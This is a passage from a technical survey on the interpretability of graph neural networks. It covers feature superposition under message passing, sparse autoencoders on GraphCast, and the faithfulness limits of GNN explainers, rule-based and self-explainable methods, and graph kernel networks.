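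However, the network does not receive the diagonal entries separately. When the only input is the degree $d_j$ of each node, the $k$-step term at node $i$ is

$$\sum_j (\tilde{A}^k)_{ij}\, d_j$$

which adds up all walks from $i$, wherever they end. Closed walks contribute to this sum, but nothing distinguishes them from the others. As with the two triangles and the ring, the sums on an isolated triangle and an isolated hexagon are equal at every depth.

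The walks are also too short to go around any of these cycles. Three layers cover only three steps, but going around a square takes four, a pentagon five and a hexagon six. A node of degree 2 therefore has the same number of closed walks of up to three steps on all three cycles, so closed walks cannot explain why hexagons shared a direction with pentagons more often than with squares.

The network can solve the task only because the cycles are not isolated. One node in each cycle is an anchor. The generator attaches up to two short side chains to it and connects the anchors of different cycles with bridges of one or two steps. Every anchor therefore has a degree of at least 3, while the other nodes on the cycle have degree 2. For each of these other nodes, the distances to the anchor in the two directions around the cycle add up to the cycle's length.

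| Cycle | Distances to the anchor in the two directions |
|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 and 2 |
| Square | 1 and 3, or 2 and 2 |
| Pentagon | 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 |
| Hexagon | 1 and 5, 2 and 4, or 3 and 3 |

In this dataset, a degree-2 node with a high-degree node one step away in one direction and two steps away in the other is always on a triangle. Message passing cannot determine whether both routes end at the same high-degree node. A three-step bridge between two different high-degree nodes would create the same pattern, but the generator never makes one. A network with perfect accuracy may therefore have learned distances to high-degree nodes instead of cycles.

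These distances also suggest a simpler reason why pentagons and hexagons overlap. A three-layer network cannot distinguish a distance of four from a distance of five. If two anchors have the same surroundings, the nodes next to the anchor on a pentagon get the same vectors as those next to the anchor on a hexagon. This affects two of the pentagon's four other nodes and two of the hexagon's five. A fourth layer would distinguish these nodes, so training deeper networks would show how much of the overlap comes from limited depth.

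### The effect of pooling

Switching from mean to maximum pooling lowered the node-level figure for every architecture. Pertl and colleagues explain that if two kinds of cycle activate the same neuron, that neuron's maximum over the graph can be the same whether one or both are present. A network that has to check for both therefore benefits from separate neurons.

Only GCN's drop of nine percentage points is clearly larger than chance would produce. With about 250 runs per figure, differences of one to three points, like those for GAT and GIN, could easily be random. At graph level, the figure fell by more than half for GCN, but it rose from 1.1% to 9.2% for GIN and rose slightly for GAT. Maximum pooling therefore does not reduce the sharing of directions in every architecture.

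A further experiment on PAIRWISE varied pooling gradually. For activations that are not negative, the power mean of a neuron's values $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

which is the ordinary mean for $p = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. Raising $p$ above 1 generally made feature directions line up with individual neurons. During training, the gradient that reaches each activation is proportional to $x_i^{p-1}$. With $p = 3$, an activation of 2 gets four times the gradient of an activation of 1, so neurons that already respond strongly to a feature tend to specialise in it. With $p = 1$ all activations get the same gradient, and no direction has an advantage.

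Pertl and colleagues also used the power mean for the last aggregation step while keeping an ordinary mean as the readout. This aligned the directions with neurons in both the node and graph vectors and reduced the number of features per axis in the node vectors. Because the data and the width stayed the same, this is their most direct evidence that the choice of aggregation affects how selective neurons become. In narrow layers, however, alignment sometimes fell again for $p$ above 2, where training was less stable.

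### Aggregation, width and training

Limited width can cause superposition without aggregation, as in the networks of Elhage and colleagues. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) likewise reports that, in small networks, the number of neurons that respond to a single feature grows with the total number of neurons. In the largest networks, the number of these single-feature neurons seemed to keep rising even after the loss had stopped improving.

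A lack of usable directions could explain the overlap in CONJUNCTION, even though the network has 16 neurons to represent four cycle lengths. In the approximation above, a three-layer network combines four terms, from $k = 0$ to $k = 3$. Because each node starts with a single number, each term adds at most one dimension. The node vectors would then occupy at most four dimensions, whatever the width. The ReLUs can add more, but not necessarily enough to reach 16.

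Training can reduce the number of dimensions further. In some PAIRWISE runs, the graph vectors occupied fewer dimensions than there were learned features, although accuracy remained high. Pertl and colleagues call this rank collapse. One of the two reasons they give is that a ReLU can set a neuron to zero on every graph, which removes a dimension completely. Replacing ReLU with a version that lets small negative values through made this much rarer.

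The loss function can also keep a network in the smaller space. Suppose the directions of two classes have a dot product of −0.5, so that evidence for one class counts against the other. Moving one direction partly into an unused dimension might change the dot product to −0.4. This weakens the evidence against the wrong class, which raises the loss, even if the extra dimension would eventually be useful. Neither mechanism requires message passing, although collapse was more common in GIN than in GCN.

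The evidence that aggregation affects sharing comes mainly from the power-mean experiment and the comparison of architectures. GCN, which smooths the most, had the most sharing in CONJUNCTION, even though all the architectures had the same width, data and training schedule. But GIN also has an additional perceptron after each sum, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of aggregation. Pertl and colleagues' results show that aggregation influences the amount of sharing, but not how much would remain without it, because they did not include a network without message passing as a control.

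### Separating the features afterwards

If features share directions, it may still be possible to separate them after training. MacMillan and Ouellette tried this on GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$v \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{4096} \alpha_j w_j, \qquad \text{at most 32 of the } \alpha_j \text{ non-zero}$$

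Here $v$ is the 512-number vector of one mesh point, each $w_j$ is a learned direction and $\alpha_j$ is its activation. The encoder calculates all 4,096 activations and keeps the 32 largest. Training used GraphCast's hidden vectors for 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals, without labels. The cyclone feature was one of these 4,096 directions.

The autoencoder features had a smaller advantage over neurons for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. The best single neuron's F1 score of 0.30 was competitive with theirs, perhaps because atmospheric rivers depend so closely on water vapour. For atmospheric blocking, in which a stalled pressure system holds up the normal flow of weather, no feature scored above 0.1, and the same layer had no similarly informative neuron.

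MacMillan and Ouellette also found features that followed Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. The researchers showed only a correlation. Other features were always active at the same points of GraphCast's mesh, whatever the weather. Some mesh points have more neighbours and longer connections than others, so these features probably reflect the structure of the graph.

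At least one of these mesh features matters, though researchers might dismiss them as artefacts. When Gu and Last (2026) removed it during forecasts in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, the error in a standard measure of air pressure patterns rose by 19% after two days. Removing a feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect. A feature can therefore be important to the network without corresponding to anything a meteorologist would recognise.

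Steering forecasts through features is less reliable. Gu and Last amplified a feature associated with convection in seven storms. This lowered the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, but only when they chose the best strength for each storm in hindsight. When they set each storm's strength using the other six, the median error was 7.4 hPa, compared with 6.4 hPa without any change. Using a feature associated with rotating air near the surface reduced the error to 2.5 hPa, but a simple statistical correction reduced it to 2.3 hPa.

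The features also depend on the autoencoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random seeds. The best cyclone feature had a median F1 score between 0.345 and 0.512, and its lead over the second-best ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. Each autoencoder spread the information about a cyclone's position over several features, but no particular "cyclone feature" recurred across them.

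The evidence is limited for other graph networks because GraphCast uses the same mesh for every forecast. The study does not show whether an autoencoder could recover a nitro group or a ring from molecules whose graphs all differ. MacMillan and Ouellette analysed only the node vectors, but GraphCast also passes information through edge vectors. No autoencoder trained on node vectors can separate nodes with identical vectors, such as those next to matching anchors on a pentagon and a hexagon in a three-layer network.

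## What blurred patterns do to explanations of decisions

Chemists who ask why a network classified a molecule as mutagenic usually get a drawing of the molecule with some atoms or bonds highlighted. Blurred neurons can make this drawing misleading, and so can the method used to produce it.

### Edge masks for single predictions

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies each message by the weight of the edge it crosses. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. In simplified form, the method minimises

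$$-\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \sigma(M_{ij})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the network's original prediction, $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $M$ contains one adjustable number per edge. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The first term grows if the original prediction becomes less likely. The second charges a price $\lambda$ for keeping edges. A further penalty pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. The result is a soft mask, and a user who wants a subgraph keeps the edges whose weights exceed some threshold.

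This search can have several correct answers when a neuron is blurred. Suppose the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2n + m - 3)$ is applied to the sulfur of a sulfamide, which has two nitrogen and two oxygen neighbours. Its value is 3. Suppose also that the prediction holds as long as the value is at least 1. The explainer can then keep both nitrogens, since 4 − 3 = 1, or either nitrogen with both oxygens, since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. In each case, deleting one more edge would change the prediction. Giving all four edges a weight of 2/3 also produces exactly 1. A threshold of 0.5 would then return all four edges, and a threshold of 0.7 would return none.

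A neuron that was active only on sulfamide sulfurs would need all four edges, so only one subgraph would work. Even neurons this selective can allow more than one explanation, though. If a molecule has two nitro groups and one is enough for the prediction, an explainer can keep either.

Fractional edge weights can also make a neuron detect a pattern that the molecule does not contain. A neuron that detects exactly one oxygen neighbour is inactive on an atom with two. But if both edges are weighted 0.5, the two messages add up to the message of a single oxygen, and the neuron activates. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, note that PGExplainer reduces this problem because its masks are nearly all-or-nothing.

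Researchers usually test an explanation by deleting parts of the graph. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph is changed or deleted, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation itself is changed or deleted. In the molecule with two nitro groups, one highlighted group is sufficient but not necessary, because the other group still supports the prediction. Whether the explanation passes therefore depends on which property is tested. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues showed more generally that an explanation can do well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another (*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, 2025).

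According to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), the problem of unfamiliar graphs is worst in the necessity test, which runs the network on what remains after the explanation is removed. The same paper warns that these measures can favour explanations with redundant parts. Scores are also hard to compare between networks, which Proszewska and Siddharth attribute to differences in decision boundaries and output scales.

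### Following the messages

An edge mask treats the network as a black box with adjustable inputs. GNN-LRP, which *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) introduced, instead traces a prediction back through the layers. It starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the layer below. For a GCN, the fraction that passes from neuron $j$ at node $v$ back to neuron $i$ at node $u$ is

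$$\frac{\Lambda_{uv}\, h_u[i]\, w_{ij}}{\sum_{u', i'} \Lambda_{u'v}\, h_{u'}[i']\, w_{i'j}}$$

where $\Lambda_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge in the aggregation and $w_{ij}$ is the network's weight between the two neurons. The denominator adds up all contributions, so the fractions sum to 1. Some versions increase the positive weights first, which gives supporting evidence a larger share.

For the carbamate carbon, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2n + m - 3)$ receives 2 from the nitrogen and 1 from each oxygen. If none of its activation of 1 is attributed to the constant, the neighbours' shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. These shares add up to the activation, whereas deleting the neighbours one at a time attributed all of it to each one. But unlike deletion, the split doesn't show that the activation requires all three neighbours.

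Repeating the division over several layers gives a score to every walk, such as oxygen to nitrogen to carbon. A walk's score reflects the combination of atoms along it, which a list of separate atom scores cannot do. To score a subgraph $S$, GNN-LRP adds up the relevance $R_W$ of every walk $W$ that stays inside it:

$$R_S = \sum_{W \subseteq S} R_W$$

The number of walks grows quickly with depth. If each atom also sends a message to itself, the three atoms of a nitro group contain 41 walks in a three-layer network and 19,601 in a ten-layer one. Xiong and colleagues avoid listing them. At each layer, their method adds up the relevance that reaches a node from the other nodes in $S$, then passes on the total. This gives the same answer as adding up the walks one by one, because $ab + ac = a(b + c)$, but the work grows only in proportion to the number of layers. They also developed a version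 that includes walks leaving the subgraph, with their weight reduced for each step outside, and found that it ranked nodes better in their tests.

*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* replaces the sums with maxima to find the highest-scoring walks without examining every walk. The search is exact for walks between neurons and approximate for walks between nodes, where each step combines many neurons.

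For one molecule, Xiong and colleagues found that a nitro group together with the neighbouring carbon ring was a strong indicator of mutagenicity. A method that scored atoms separately missed this joint contribution. Luo and colleagues left carbon rings out of their reference explanations, so they would have counted the ring as an error. Xiong and colleagues cite experimental studies that support including the ring.

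Walk scores follow the network's own messages, but they can still suggest that the network detected a shape it cannot detect. In the earlier example, the two-triangle graph and the six-node ring each contain 24 two-step walks. With a two-layer network that sums only the neighbours, all of these walks have the same score, because every node has the same vector. One triangle contains 12 of the walks, so it gets half of the total relevance. Three consecutive nodes on the ring contain only 6, so they get a quarter. A reader might conclude that the triangle mattered more to the network's output, although that output is identical for both graphs. The difference comes entirely from the number of walks inside the subgraph that the reader chose.

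### Graphs generated to represent a class

Model-level methods can avoid choosing a subgraph by building a new graph that the network assigns to a given class. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, search for a graph $G$ that maximises

$$s_c(G) + \mu \cos(h_G, \bar{h}_c)$$

where $s_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, $h_G$ is the vector for the generated graph and $\bar{h}_c$ is the average vector of the training graphs in that class. The second term is there to keep the result realistic. Without it, the method found graphs with much higher scores for the mutagenic class of MUTAG, but they contained no nitro group at all.

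Gradient ascent cannot add or remove a whole edge, so GNNInterpreter gives each possible edge a probability and adjusts that instead. At each step, it samples soft versions of the graph and changes the probabilities to improve the objective. At the end, it draws an ordinary graph from the probabilities.

The most informative test used a synthetic dataset called Motif. Each graph has coloured nodes and may contain a house, a house with crossed edges (House-X), a complete graph of four nodes (Complete-4) or one of five (Complete-5). Graphs with none of these form a fifth class. A GCN classified 99.64% of test graphs correctly. GNNInterpreter reproduced the house and Complete-5 exactly, but its graphs for House-X and Complete-4 differed from the real motifs. The GCN still assigned these graphs to those classes with probability 1.

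Wang and Shen suspected that the network was checking the number and colours of each node's neighbours. They drew eight shapes that passed this check without being House-X and attached each one to the same 5,000 base graphs. The network classified between 55% and 88% of the resulting graphs as House-X, depending on the shape, compared with 99.8% for the real motif. This is direct evidence that the network as a whole detects a fuzzy pattern, which the generated graph had helped them find.

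The check for Complete-4 was whether every node had three neighbours in different colours. Seven false shapes passed. Six of them got an average probability of about 0.6 for that class, but the seventh got less than 0.001, so the network must have used something more than the proposed rule.

Message passing makes some errors of this kind hard to avoid. If the corners of a cube are coloured with four colours so that opposite corners match, each corner has three neighbours in the other three colours, exactly like a node in a complete graph of four differently coloured nodes. Nodes of the same colour in the two shapes have the same computation tree, so no message-passing network can distinguish them when the shapes stand alone. Attaching each shape to a base graph makes the nodes distinguishable, but the network still has to learn to use the difference.

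A generator can also miss a motif because of its own limitations. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) compares GNNInterpreter with a new method, also called GIN-Graph, on the same networks. The name stands for "Generative Interpretation Network" and is unrelated to the GIN architecture. The method trains a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated graphs from real ones. It also rewards the generator when the network under study assigns the generated graphs to the chosen class.

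On Motif, their network correctly classified between 99.13% and 100% of the graphs with each motif. After they removed the motifs, it assigned at most 0.17% to the original class. A correct network should do this, because a graph without its motif belongs to the fifth class. The result shows that the classification depended on something in the motif, but not that it depended on the exact shape. A network that treated Wang and Shen's false shapes as motifs could give the same result, provided the base graphs contained nothing similar.

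GNNInterpreter missed three of the four motifs on this network, even though Yue and colleagues tried 1,000 combinations of settings and chose the best graphs. One reason they give is that the vectors of the bare motifs, which have four or five nodes, lay far from those of the full graphs, which have more than fifty.

Suppose one neuron has the value 1 on motif nodes, another has the value 1 on all other nodes, and the readout takes the mean. A graph of 57 nodes with a five-node motif has the vector (0.09, 0.91), while the motif alone has (1, 0). The cosine between them is only about 0.1, so the term in GNNInterpreter's objective that rewards realistic graphs penalises the correct motif for lacking a background. A sum readout would have the same effect, because it changes the vectors' lengths but not their directions.

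GIN-Graph produced all four motifs, but only after Yue and colleagues had pruned the training graphs to remove nodes that mattered little to the prediction. Without pruning, it generated a dense cluster joined to a sparse background. The generator was trained to imitate the pruned graphs, which still contained the complete motifs, so it could have copied the exact motifs from them even if the network accepted looser versions.

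The network was at fault in Wang and Shen's experiment, because it accepted shapes that were not House-X. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, GNNInterpreter failed to find motifs that another generator could produce, but nobody tested whether the network accepted false shapes. A generated graph is best treated as a hypothesis about what the network accepts, which can be checked by testing the network on near misses.

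Even a correct hypothesis may explain little about a class that the network uses as a default. The graph that GNNInterpreter generated for non-mutagenic molecules contained no distinctive pattern, yet the network gave it a probability of 1 of being non-mutagenic. The network also gave random graphs an average probability of 0.93 for that class.

### Rules and the subgraphs that illustrate them

A rule-based explanation has two parts that can fail separately. The rule combines abstract concepts, such as clusters of hidden vectors, and drawings of subgraphs show the user what each concept means. *LogicXGNN* points out that earlier methods measured fidelity only for the rule. A rule can reproduce the network's predictions very well even when the subgraphs shown with it are wrong.

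GraphTrail builds rules from computation trees and then converts those trees into subgraphs for the user. Some of the subgraphs were chemically impossible, for example with a hydrogen atom in a ring. A programming error caused this, so the invalid subgraphs are not evidence that aggregation blurred the patterns. The code matched atom types to nodes by their position in two lists, which is correct only if both lists are in the same order. They were not always, and a comment in the code marked this assumption as incorrect. GraphTrail's developers acknowledged the problem.

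To measure what the user actually sees, LogicXGNN's developers check whether the illustrated subgraphs occur in each test graph and apply the rule to the answers. Data-grounded fidelity is the weighted share of graphs for which this gives the network's prediction:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D = \frac{\sum_G w_{y(G)}\, \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{rule}}(G) = y(G)]}{\sum_G w_{y(G)}}$$

Here $y(G)$ is the network's prediction, $\hat{y}_{\text{rule}}(G)$ is the rule's prediction, and the weights $w$ keep a large class from dominating the score. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. A graph counts as an error if it satisfies no class's rule or the rules of more than one class.

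The table compares this measure with the original fidelity, which uses the abstract concepts. GLGExplainer, described earlier, is the 2022 method that clusters the subgraphs a local explainer returns. All figures are percentages for GCNs, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, subgraphs | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, subgraphs | LogicXGNN, subgraphs and grounding rules |
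|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules found | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB-Binary | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

GraphTrail fell from 97.2% to 50.0% on BBBP because none of its subgraphs for that dataset was valid. It produces a rule for only one class and assigns every graph that doesn't match to the other. Without valid subgraphs, the rule matched nothing, so all graphs were assigned to the default class, which is correct for only one of the two classes. The drop on Mutagenicity was much smaller. *LogicXGNN* states in its introduction that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs was valid there either, but its results table gives 61.9%.

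GLGExplainer's subgraphs were valid, but on Mutagenicity a subgraph for one class was contained in a subgraph for the other, so a molecule with the larger subgraph could satisfy the rules for both classes. Also, no single subgraph can represent a cluster that mixes dissimilar subgraphs well. Blurred vectors or noise in the local explainer could cause such mixing.

The comparison favours LogicXGNN in one respect. For the older methods, a concept counts as present only if its exact subgraph occurs in the graph. For LogicXGNN, a neighbourhood may also count if it has the right shape and its atoms satisfy a learned condition, and this looser match covers more graphs. The reported scores are also the best over several sizes of decision tree.

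LogicXGNN's predicates have two parts. One is a code for the shape of a node's receptive field, without atom types. The other records which of a few selected neurons exceed their thresholds on that node. A decision tree chooses the neurons and thresholds from the averaged graph vectors, and the method then applies the same thresholds to individual nodes. This is an approximation because, although at least one node must exceed a threshold whenever the average does, a node can also exceed it when the average does not.

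The shape code can also make distinctions that the network does not. In a one-layer network with identical node features, a node in a triangle has the same vector as the middle node of a three-node path. Their receptive fields differ, so LogicXGNN assigns them to separate predicates. A rule that uses only one of these predicates reflects a regularity in the data that the network could not have used at that node.

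LogicXGNN uses a further decision tree to describe which atoms make a predicate true, and the tree's output can show how varied a neuron's pattern is. One predicate for BBBP, for example, holds in two cases. In the first, a certain position contains exactly one oxygen, and at least one bond in a certain group joins carbon to oxygen. In the second, that position contains no oxygen, at least two bonds in the group join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen. No single subgraph covers both cases. LogicXGNN therefore describes a fuzzy pattern accurately without making it sharper, and lists the five most common subgraphs that fit.

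On BAMultiShapes, the rules recovered the correct combinations of house, grid and wheel when the tree was ten levels deep. But the explanations varied between runs. On Mutagenicity, 67% of LogicXGNN's subgraphs appeared in all three runs, compared with 40% for GLGExplainer and 38% for GraphTrail. Each run trained a new network, so some of this variation may reflect real differences in what the networks learned.

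### Reporting subtrees instead of subgraphs

*TreeX* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the trees that message passing processes. A graph with $n$ nodes has only $n$ full computation trees of a given depth, one for each node, but a vast number of possible subgraphs. TreeX represents each tree by its root's final vector, so it needs to run the network only once per graph.

TreeX then sorts the vectors from each graph into clusters. For each cluster, the edges that appear in the most corresponding trees form a local concept. TreeX then clusters the local concepts from all graphs into groups. Finally, it learns how strongly each group counts for each class by passing weighted sums of the groups' vectors to the network's own classifier.

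Lu and colleagues proved that the root's vector identifies exactly one tree if the aggregation and update functions are injective, as they can be in GIN. Otherwise, one vector can stand for several trees, and choosing one of them adds information that the network discarded.

Clustering also requires similar vectors to represent similar trees, which injectivity doesn't ensure. In the decimal code from earlier, one nitrogen and two oxygens sum to 0.12. One nitrogen, one oxygen and seven carbons sum to 0.117, which is closer to 0.12 than the 0.13 for one nitrogen and three oxygens. A cluster around 0.12 could therefore combine an atom with three neighbours and an atom with nine. Training may place similar trees closer together than this code does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

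TreeX's last step turns trees back into subgraphs, which are easier to read. This brings back the problem with highlighted triangles, because identical trees can be drawn as a closed triangle in one subgraph and as part of a ring in another. TreeX would have to show the tree itself to describe only what the network could use.

### Networks that select their own explanations

A self-explainable GNN typically has an extractor, which selects a subgraph, and a classifier, which makes the prediction from that subgraph. If the classifier receives node vectors computed on the whole graph, message passing can make the prediction depend on nodes outside the subgraph, even though the design seems to rule this out. For example, after two layers of message passing, the vector of a ring carbon attached to a nitro group contains information about the nitrogen and both oxygens. The extractor could select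 that carbon alone and the classifier could still recognise the nitro group, but the user would see only the carbon highlighted.

The classifier can avoid this leak by starting again from the selected nodes' original features and passing messages only between those nodes. It then cannot detect the oxygens from the carbon's vector.

Even without such a leak, it is unclear what a user can learn from the selected subgraph. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra et al., 2025) analyses several common designs that penalise large selections, including GSAT and GISST. It assumes that the classifier labels every graph correctly and that the extractor makes all-or-nothing choices. Under these assumptions, training reaches its optimum exactly when the extractor returns a smallest subgraph that has the same label as the whole graph. The paper calls this a trivial explanation, and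 a graph can have several.

Trivial explanations work well when the label depends on whether a motif is present. If a class consists of all molecules with a nitro group, the trivial explanation, which is the smallest subgraph with the right label, is a nitro group. That group guarantees the label, whatever the rest of the molecule contains. Azzolin and colleagues proved that the same holds for every rule of the form "the graph contains certain nodes with certain properties", as long as the graph being explained satisfies the rule.

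For other rules, the same explanation can fit different classifiers. Suppose one classifier accepts any graph with at least one edge, while another accepts only graphs without isolated nodes. For every graph that both accept, the two classifiers have the same trivial explanations, which are all the single edges. A user who saw one highlighted edge could not tell which classifier had made the decision, even after collecting explanations from many accepted graphs.

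Trivial explanations can also fail standard tests of faithfulness. In a graph with several edges, one edge is enough for the first classifier to make its prediction, but deleting that edge doesn't change the prediction because another remains. The one-edge explanation therefore has the highest possible sufficiency but zero necessity. Azzolin and colleagues' faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is also zero. Only the entire graph would get the best score, and that explanation would help the user little. Azzolin and colleagues expect similar results for many post-hoc explainers, including GNNExplainer, because those also look for a minimal subgraph.

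The assumption of a perfect classifier matters when patterns are blurred. A network that classifies Wang and Shen's false House-X shapes as House-X may do the same with an incomplete House-X. The smallest subgraph that preserves its prediction would then be smaller than the true motif. It would correctly explain the network's prediction but misidentify the pattern that defines the class.

Some rules have no natural subgraph. In one of Azzolin and colleagues' datasets, the label depends on whether red or blue nodes are more common. They therefore added a simple linear model alongside the self-explainable network and trained a final component to combine the two. On this dataset, the combined model relied on the linear part, and they could read the correct rule from it. The combined model also did better on graphs from a different distribution, with accuracy rising from 85% to 100% in one test.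 But accuracy fell from 62% to 43% in a test on a dataset of motifs.

### Explanations that carry a code

Even when the classifier sees nothing outside the selected subgraph, the choice of subgraph can convey the answer. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with another example of red and blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both unrelated to the label. The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier can then predict the label from the selected node's colour alone.

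This network can be perfectly accurate, but its explanations are useless because they highlight a green or violet node and omit the comparison that determined the answer. Azzolin and colleagues proved that five self-explainable designs can reach the best possible value of their training objectives while giving explanations like these. This requires only that the same set of nodes, one for each class, occurs in every graph.

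Blurred patterns do not cause this failure. The green and violet nodes are perfectly distinct, and the extractor may count the red and blue nodes exactly. An explanation can therefore fail completely even if every neuron is selective. Message passing alone could not produce this code, because the green and violet nodes are isolated and receive no messages, so the extractor needs some other source of information about the whole graph.

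To test whether networks could learn such codes, Azzolin and colleagues added a training term that rewarded irrelevant explanations they had chosen. Across three designs and four datasets, the selected nodes matched the planted ones with an F1 score above 92% in 11 of the 12 cases. Accuracy usually changed little. On MUTAG, for example, GSAT's accuracy was 80.6% with normal training and 79.6% with the planted explanations. The code raised accuracy in one case, where a design called DIR correctly classified 41.8% of graphs made from handwritten digits after normal training and 94.7% when it could encode its answer in background pixels.

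Someone could use this method to hide a network's reliance on a protected attribute. Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks to highlight the parts people would expect while relying on others, so agreement with a chemist's expectations is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. They found that such codes can also arise in normal training, without anyone planting them.

Many tests of faithfulness do not detect the problem. In the example above, suppose the network selects the green node and a tester deletes everything else. No red or blue nodes remain, so the extractor still selects green and the prediction stays the same. The explanation therefore appears sufficient. Replacing the deleted part with nodes from a graph that has more blue nodes would reveal the failure, because the prediction would change. For this reason, Azzolin and colleagues propose EST, a measure that combines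 several kinds of change, and they found it more reliable than existing measures.

### How much depends on the network

The quality of an explanation may also depend on the network's architecture. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) ran a range of explainers on eight architectures to investigate why some networks are easier to explain than others.

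The rules in *LogicXGNN* were not consistently better for GIN, which sums, than for GCN, which uses normalised weights. We might expect them to be if averaging made networks harder to explain. Their fidelity was higher for GIN on three of five datasets, but by less than one percentage point each time. It was higher for GCN on Mutagenicity, by 3.4 points, and on BBBP, by 5.2. Fidelity measures how well the rules reproduce a network's predictions, so these differences do not show which network had sharper neurons.

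LogicXGNN's highest scores came from the least accurate networks. On BAMultiShapes, GAT and GraphSAGE classified only 47.5% of the test graphs correctly, while LogicXGNN reproduced 100% of their predictions. Both networks probably put every graph in the same class, so a rule could match their predictions without including a house, a grid or a wheel.

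## Comparing each neighbourhood with a learned small graph

Explainers have to infer what a neuron responds to, because its weights do not look like a subgraph. Graph kernel networks instead give each unit its own small graph, called a filter. The unit's activation on a node measures how similar the filter is to the subgraph around that node. Training adjusts the filter's edges and node features, so a chemist should be able to see what the unit detects by looking at the filter.

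### From neighbourhood to prediction

For each node $v$, the network extracts the ego-net $G_v$ out to a chosen distance and compares it with each filter $H_i$ using a graph kernel $K$, a function that scores the similarity of two graphs. With 16 filters and a molecule of 30 atoms, this gives 480 scores. The network combines each filter's scores over the whole molecule, usually by adding them, and a perceptron predicts the class from the 16 totals.

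Extracting the subgraph around each node already overcomes one limit of message passing. As Cosmo, Bronstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Graph Kernel Neural Networks*, this subgraph is a triangle for every node in the two separate triangles, but a three-node path for every node in the six-node ring. Extracting subgraphs also distinguishes decalin from bicyclopentyl. The atoms within two bonds of a carbon on the far side of a ring form a closed ring of five in bicyclopentyl and an open chain of five in decalin.

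Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis (2020) proposed an early version, RWGNN, in *Random Walk Graph Neural Networks*. It compares its filters with the whole input graph. KerGNN, which Feng, You and colleagues (2022) introduced in *KerGNNs*, compares its filters with the subgraph around each node. Both use the random walk kernel.

### Counting shared walks

The random walk kernel counts pairs of walks of equal length, one in each graph. It does this on a product graph, whose nodes are pairs made of one node from $G$ and one from $H$. An edge joins two pairs if both the $G$ nodes and the $H$ nodes are adjacent. For graphs without labels, the kernel is

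$$K(G,H) = \sum_{p=0}^{P} \lambda_p\, \mathbf{1}^\top A_\times^{p}\, \mathbf{1}$$

where $A_\times$ is the adjacency matrix of the product graph, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\lambda_p$ is the weight given to walks of $p$ steps. Each term is simply the number of $p$-step walks in $G$ times the number in $H$. The table works this out for a triangle and a three-node path, with all weights equal to 1.

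| Steps | Walks in triangle | Walks in path | Triangle with triangle | Triangle with path | Path with path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 36 | 24 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 144 | 72 | 36 |
| Total | | | 189 | 105 | 61 |

A triangle filter therefore gives a path 56% of the score it gives another triangle. A path filter gives a triangle a higher score (105) than another path (61), and the triangle filter gives a clique of four nodes a higher score (516) than another triangle, so an exact match doesn't always score highest. Dividing each score by the geometric mean of the scores the two graphs get when each is compared with itself would give exact matches the top score of 1, but the triangle and the path would still score 0.98.

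The similarity measure can thus blur patterns again, even though the network extracted the exact subgraph. A later layer could separate responses of 189 and 105 at a single node, but the network usually adds up the nodes' responses first. The triangle filter's total response is 2,835 both on five separate triangles and on a ring of 27 nodes, so the network needs another filter to distinguish them. In RWGNN, no filter can distinguish the two triangles from the six-node ring if all nodes have the same features, because both graphs contain equally many walks of every length.

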